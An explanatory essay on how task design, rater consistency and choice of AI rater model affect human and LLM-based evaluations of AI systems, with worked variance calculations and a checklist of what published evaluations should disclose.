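Suppose raters compare a company's new model with its old one. Under the first design, 58% of 400 judgments favour the new model. Under the second, 50% of another 400 do. The difference is 8 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.58 × 0.42/400 + 0.50 × 0.50/400) = 0.035, or 3.5 points.

The 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 3.5, or about 1 to 15 points. The design probably matters, but the effect could be trivial or very large. A company that ran only the first design could truthfully advertise a clear win, even though the second design produced a tie.

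This calculation treats all 800 judgments as independent, which they rarely are. If each rater makes ten judgments and one rater's judgments have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. The interval then runs from about −1.5 to 17.5 points, so chance could explain the difference.

Small tests can also miss effects that matter. Detecting a 5-point difference with 80% probability takes about 1,570 independent judgments per design, so finding no significant difference with 100 per design is only weak evidence that the designs give the same result. The test needn't increase the budget, though, because an evaluator who has already paid for 3,000 judgments can collect half of them under each design.

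Whoever picks the designs can influence the outcome. A developer could compare two nearly identical screens and claim that its result is robust, while a critic could include a design that nobody would use. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people answer the same 960 questions about images under four viewing conditions. People answered 66.9% correctly when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited viewing time. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people under the first condition and only 6 under the second.

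The 80-millisecond condition is useful for studying perception, but it would be a strange way to measure how well people answer questions about pictures. When people had unlimited time but saw the question only after the image, they scored 75.8%. The gap between the two conditions without a time limit is about 5 points rather than 14, and it better indicates how much the choice between reasonable designs matters here. If a developer and an auditor disagree about what is reasonable, each could pick one design before the test.

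### Reliability and sensitivity

Evaluators often check whether a result is repeatable, but a repeatable result can still depend on the design. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a 2026 report by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), distinguishes reliability from sensitivity. Reliability means getting consistent results when repeating a process under the same conditions. Sensitivity is how much the results change when the process changes in a reasonable way.

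In the advertising experiment by Ai and colleagues, people's preferences were highly reliable but also highly sensitive to labelling. Random halves of the data gave almost the same preferences, with a reliability of 0.975 for labelled adverts and 0.966 for unlabelled ones, but the label changed which placement people liked best.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "instrument uncertainty" for the spread in results that comes from choosing among defensible task designs. Reiter, Kern and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 human judgments that Kern and colleagues had collected on five versions of a tweet-labelling screen. The estimated share of offensive tweets had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across the five versions, and the estimated share of hate speech had a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

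An ordinary margin of error leaves this spread out. If p is the share of tweets that raters label offensive, n the number of tweets and D the number of designs that the evaluator averages over, then

total variance = design variance/D + p(1 − p)/n.

For offensive language, p is about 0.565 and n is 3,000. Measured in squared percentage points, the sampling variance is 0.8 and the design variance is 3.3², or about 11. Their sum is roughly 14 times the sampling variance. Reiter and colleagues report 13 to 15 times for the two labels, although this simple calculation gives only about 11 times for hate speech.

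| What the evaluator collects | Usual 95% margin | Margin including the design |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tweets, one design | ±1.8 points | ±6.7 points |
| 30,000 tweets, one design | ±0.6 points | ±6.5 points |
| 3,000 tweets, averaged over five designs | ±1.8 points | ±3.4 points |

Using ten times as many tweets would shrink the published margin of error to about a third but hardly reduce the real uncertainty. Hiring more raters under one design has the same limitation. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared preferences for the same content as text and as audio, found that three or four raters per item gave moderate reliability. Good reliability would have cost nine times as much as a single rater. But adding raters who judged only text, however many, would not have revealed that cut-offs suited to text misclassify preferences for audio.

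The figures in the table are rough. They treat the five screens as a random sample of all defensible designs, but the screens weren't chosen at random. With only five screens, a measured standard deviation of 3.3 points is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 2 to 9.5, if the effects of different designs follow a bell curve. Part of the spread may also come from who happened to be in each group. If individual raters' rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, the averages of groups of about 184 people would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points by chance alone. That would explain a tenth of the variance for offensive language and a sixth for hate speech.

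Averaging over designs reduces the influence of any one design, but the average is not necessarily closer to the truth. If four of the five screens share a flaw, the average will mostly reflect that flaw.

### AI raters

Companies increasingly use language models as raters, and these models can be more sensitive to the design than people are. Reiter and colleagues had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under twelve designs, three times each. The designs varied in whether the model got both questions in one request, whether it saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence.

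Agreement between runs with the same model and design had a median kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. When only the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. Agreement with the human majority was 0.54. The table shows the standard deviation that each source of variation added to the estimated share of tweets with each label.

| Source of variation | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
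| Sampling of tweets | 0.75 points | 0.86 points |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 points | 0.38 points |
| Task design | 5.60 points | 5.72 points |
| Choice of model | 3.25 points | 6.93 points |
| All sources combined | 6.53 points | 9.03 points |

The combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squares, so the largest sources dominate it. Total variance was 77 times the sampling variance for offensive language and 111 times for hate speech. A company that repeated one set-up many times would therefore measure the smallest source of variation in the table. The estimated share of hate speech in the same tweets ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design.

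These totals include the choice of model, which has no exact equivalent in the human data. For a fairer comparison, Reiter and colleagues used only the designs without a confidence question, since the human raters weren't given one. In those designs, the AI raters' spread across designs was 1.4 times the human spread for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech.

Asking for both labels together had opposite effects on people and models. People applied the offensive label about 6 points less often when both labels were on one screen. Models applied it 2.7 points more often, on average, when a single request asked for both labels with offensive language first. The two comparisons differed slightly, because people who saw two screens still answered both questions, while the models handled each question in a separate request. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that a design tested on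 people will work the same way on a model. Results from one model may not transfer to another either, since batching tweets increased hate speech labels for three models and reduced them for four.

Reiter and colleagues also conclude that a model's stated confidence can't replace a comparison of designs, though their figures suggest it still has some use. Given two tweets, only one of which changed label between designs, the model's confidence was lower for the one that changed 68% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and label. An evaluator could use confidence to choose tweets for human review, but not to tell how far the overall estimate would move between designs. Asking for confidence also raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

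The seven models did not include Claude or Gemini, and one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, often gave inconsistent answers even under a fixed design. Labels such as "offensive" are unusually open to interpretation. The effects may be much larger or smaller for newer models or factual questions, so evaluators need to test the model and task they plan to use.

### Whether people agree with themselves

Comparing groups shows whether the average changed. It takes repeated questions to the same person to show whether individual judgments are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four such tests:

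| What the evaluator changes | What the evaluator asks | What inconsistent answers may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The same question in a later session | The rater has no settled opinion |
| Wording | An equivalent question or item in different words | The rater formed the judgment from cues in the wording |
| Order | The same pair of answers, reversed | The rater took a shortcut |
| Related items | Several items that involve the same value | The rater has no coherent position |

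Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers. *PluriHarms* (2026) contains US raters' judgments of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the same person's scores for two near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent.

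Only 44 of the 136 pairs in PRISM allow a clean comparison, because they involved exactly the same answer from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as cases where the person had no real preference and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They examined only inconsistent cases, so the 44 pairs can't show how often people contradict themselves.

The PluriHarms analysis rests on seven pairs of prompts. The researchers found them with software that scores similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, and accepted any pair that scored at least 0.7. Some of these pairs differed in important ways. For example, a prompt about gaining the trust of children under 12 was paired with one about teenagers aged 14 to 16. One researcher then judged three of the pairs equivalent, but even these are debatable. In one, the first prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses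 in an app "without exploiting them", while the second asks for "detailed steps". A rater could reasonably consider the second more harmful. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 hardly changed the rate of inconsistency, but a stricter threshold of 0.8 couldn't be tested because no pair scored that high.

#### Could it just be inattention?

A simpler explanation is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that even raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent, and that the inconsistency depended on the content and wording. But someone can pass a few checks and still move a slider carelessly when rating "Hello".

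The averages help separate the explanations, because careless answers should scatter in both directions, whereas an effect of wording should move the whole group. On the reactor pair, 24% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, and the average fell from 80 to 65, which suggests that the wording had an effect. On the security pair, 22% gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. Carelessness or disagreement about which version was worse could explain that result. On a harmless pair about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% gave scores that far apart.

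The remedy depends on the cause. Better pay and more time may help inattentive raters, but attentive raters with no opinion need a "can't tell" option.

#### The 18.6% of verdicts that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known figure, 18.6%, comes from a different measure. They calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of prompts scored by the same person. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict on whether it was harmful. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to combine the two counts. Removing the less consistent half flipped only about 11% of the verdicts.

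The measure also has a serious weakness. Prompts on one theme can range from mild to dangerous, so a careful rater who tells them apart will have varied scores and look inconsistent, while someone who calls every prompt about self-harm dangerous will look consistent. This could explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Filtering may therefore have removed some of the more discerning raters. Ghafouri and colleagues also don't report how many verdicts would change with a random half of the raters, which is the natural comparison.

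The flips show that the choice of raters can change a five-person verdict, but they are weak evidence that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

#### Repeating questions in practice

Other studies show how much consistency depends on the task. In the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same AI answer only 68% of the time overall. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate the similarity of pairs of answers on a five-point scale, then rate the same pairs in reverse order after a long delay. Every repeated rating was within one point of the first. But different people agreed only modestly about overall similarity (0.37, where 1 is perfect), so people can be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other. *From Ground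 Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical method for determining whether a task has one shared answer or people legitimately see it differently.

Repeating questions is cheap. At 50 cents a judgment, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, so someone who judges only 50 items would need to repeat 30% to 40% of them.

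### When an unstable result is still usable

A conclusion can hold even when the measurements behind it change with the design. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, people labelled more tweets offensive than hateful with all five screen designs, so this conclusion is safe. The claim that offensive tweets were twice as common as hateful ones is less safe, because the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 2.1.

The same applies to a safety review with a fixed limit. If the limit is 5% harmful answers and three designs give 1%, 2% and 3%, the choice of design doesn't affect the decision. But if they give 3%, 5% and 7%, the choice does affect it, and the reviewers should follow a rule they set beforehand, such as relying on the worst result, so that nobody can choose a design after seeing the numbers.

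A comparison of models rated under the same design can also hold even if the design affected their scores. Suppose raters call 30% of model A's answers offensive and 24% of model B's. If another screen would have added 6 points to both, the gap is 6 points either way. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends a further precaution for machine translation: having the same rater judge every system's translation of a given document, so that a harsh rater affects all the systems. In the study's English–Chinese data, two raters' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of 0.29 on single documents, but 0.85 across all the documents both had judged. The study repeated the same design, so its results don't show whether the rankings would hold under a different one.

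A fixed design doesn't protect a comparison if it has different effects on the things being compared. If model B's answers are mostly borderline, the other screen might add 12 points to B and only 6 to A, and the gap would disappear. Kang and colleagues' comparison of people with AI models is an extreme case, because the time limit affected only the people. Comparisons over time have a similar problem if the design changes partway through.

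Evaluators can check for unequal effects by testing both models under both designs, but measuring a change in the gap between the models as precisely as a change in a single percentage takes about four times as many judgments. Evaluators running a small review will rarely have enough, so they should describe their comparison as holding only for the design they used.

### What a published evaluation should disclose

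Readers usually get too little information to judge whether the setting changed the result. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced tests of how well AI models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 included no human results for comparison. Only one paper stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one stated the screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks how many people took part, how researchers recruited them, how long they had and how their test differed from the AI's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with that standard. The developers reported many details inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three reports.

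The Audit Cards checklist covers an auditor's appointment and funding. For the judgments themselves, a published evaluation should disclose:

- the exact question, answer scale and instructions, with a picture or working copy of the screen;
- how the evaluator selected the items, and which version of the model produced them;
- the order of the items, the time allowed, any aids, and whether raters knew which model they were judging;
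- the number of raters, their qualifications, recruitment, training and pay, and how many the evaluator removed and why;
- the number of judgments per item, the agreement between raters, and their consistency on repeated items;
- the treatment of ties, "can't tell" and missing answers;
- for AI raters, the model version, full prompt, settings, batch size and date;
- the results under every design the evaluator tried, with margins of error that allow for several judgments by the same person;
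- who made each of these decisions, which ones came before the results, and what changed afterwards.
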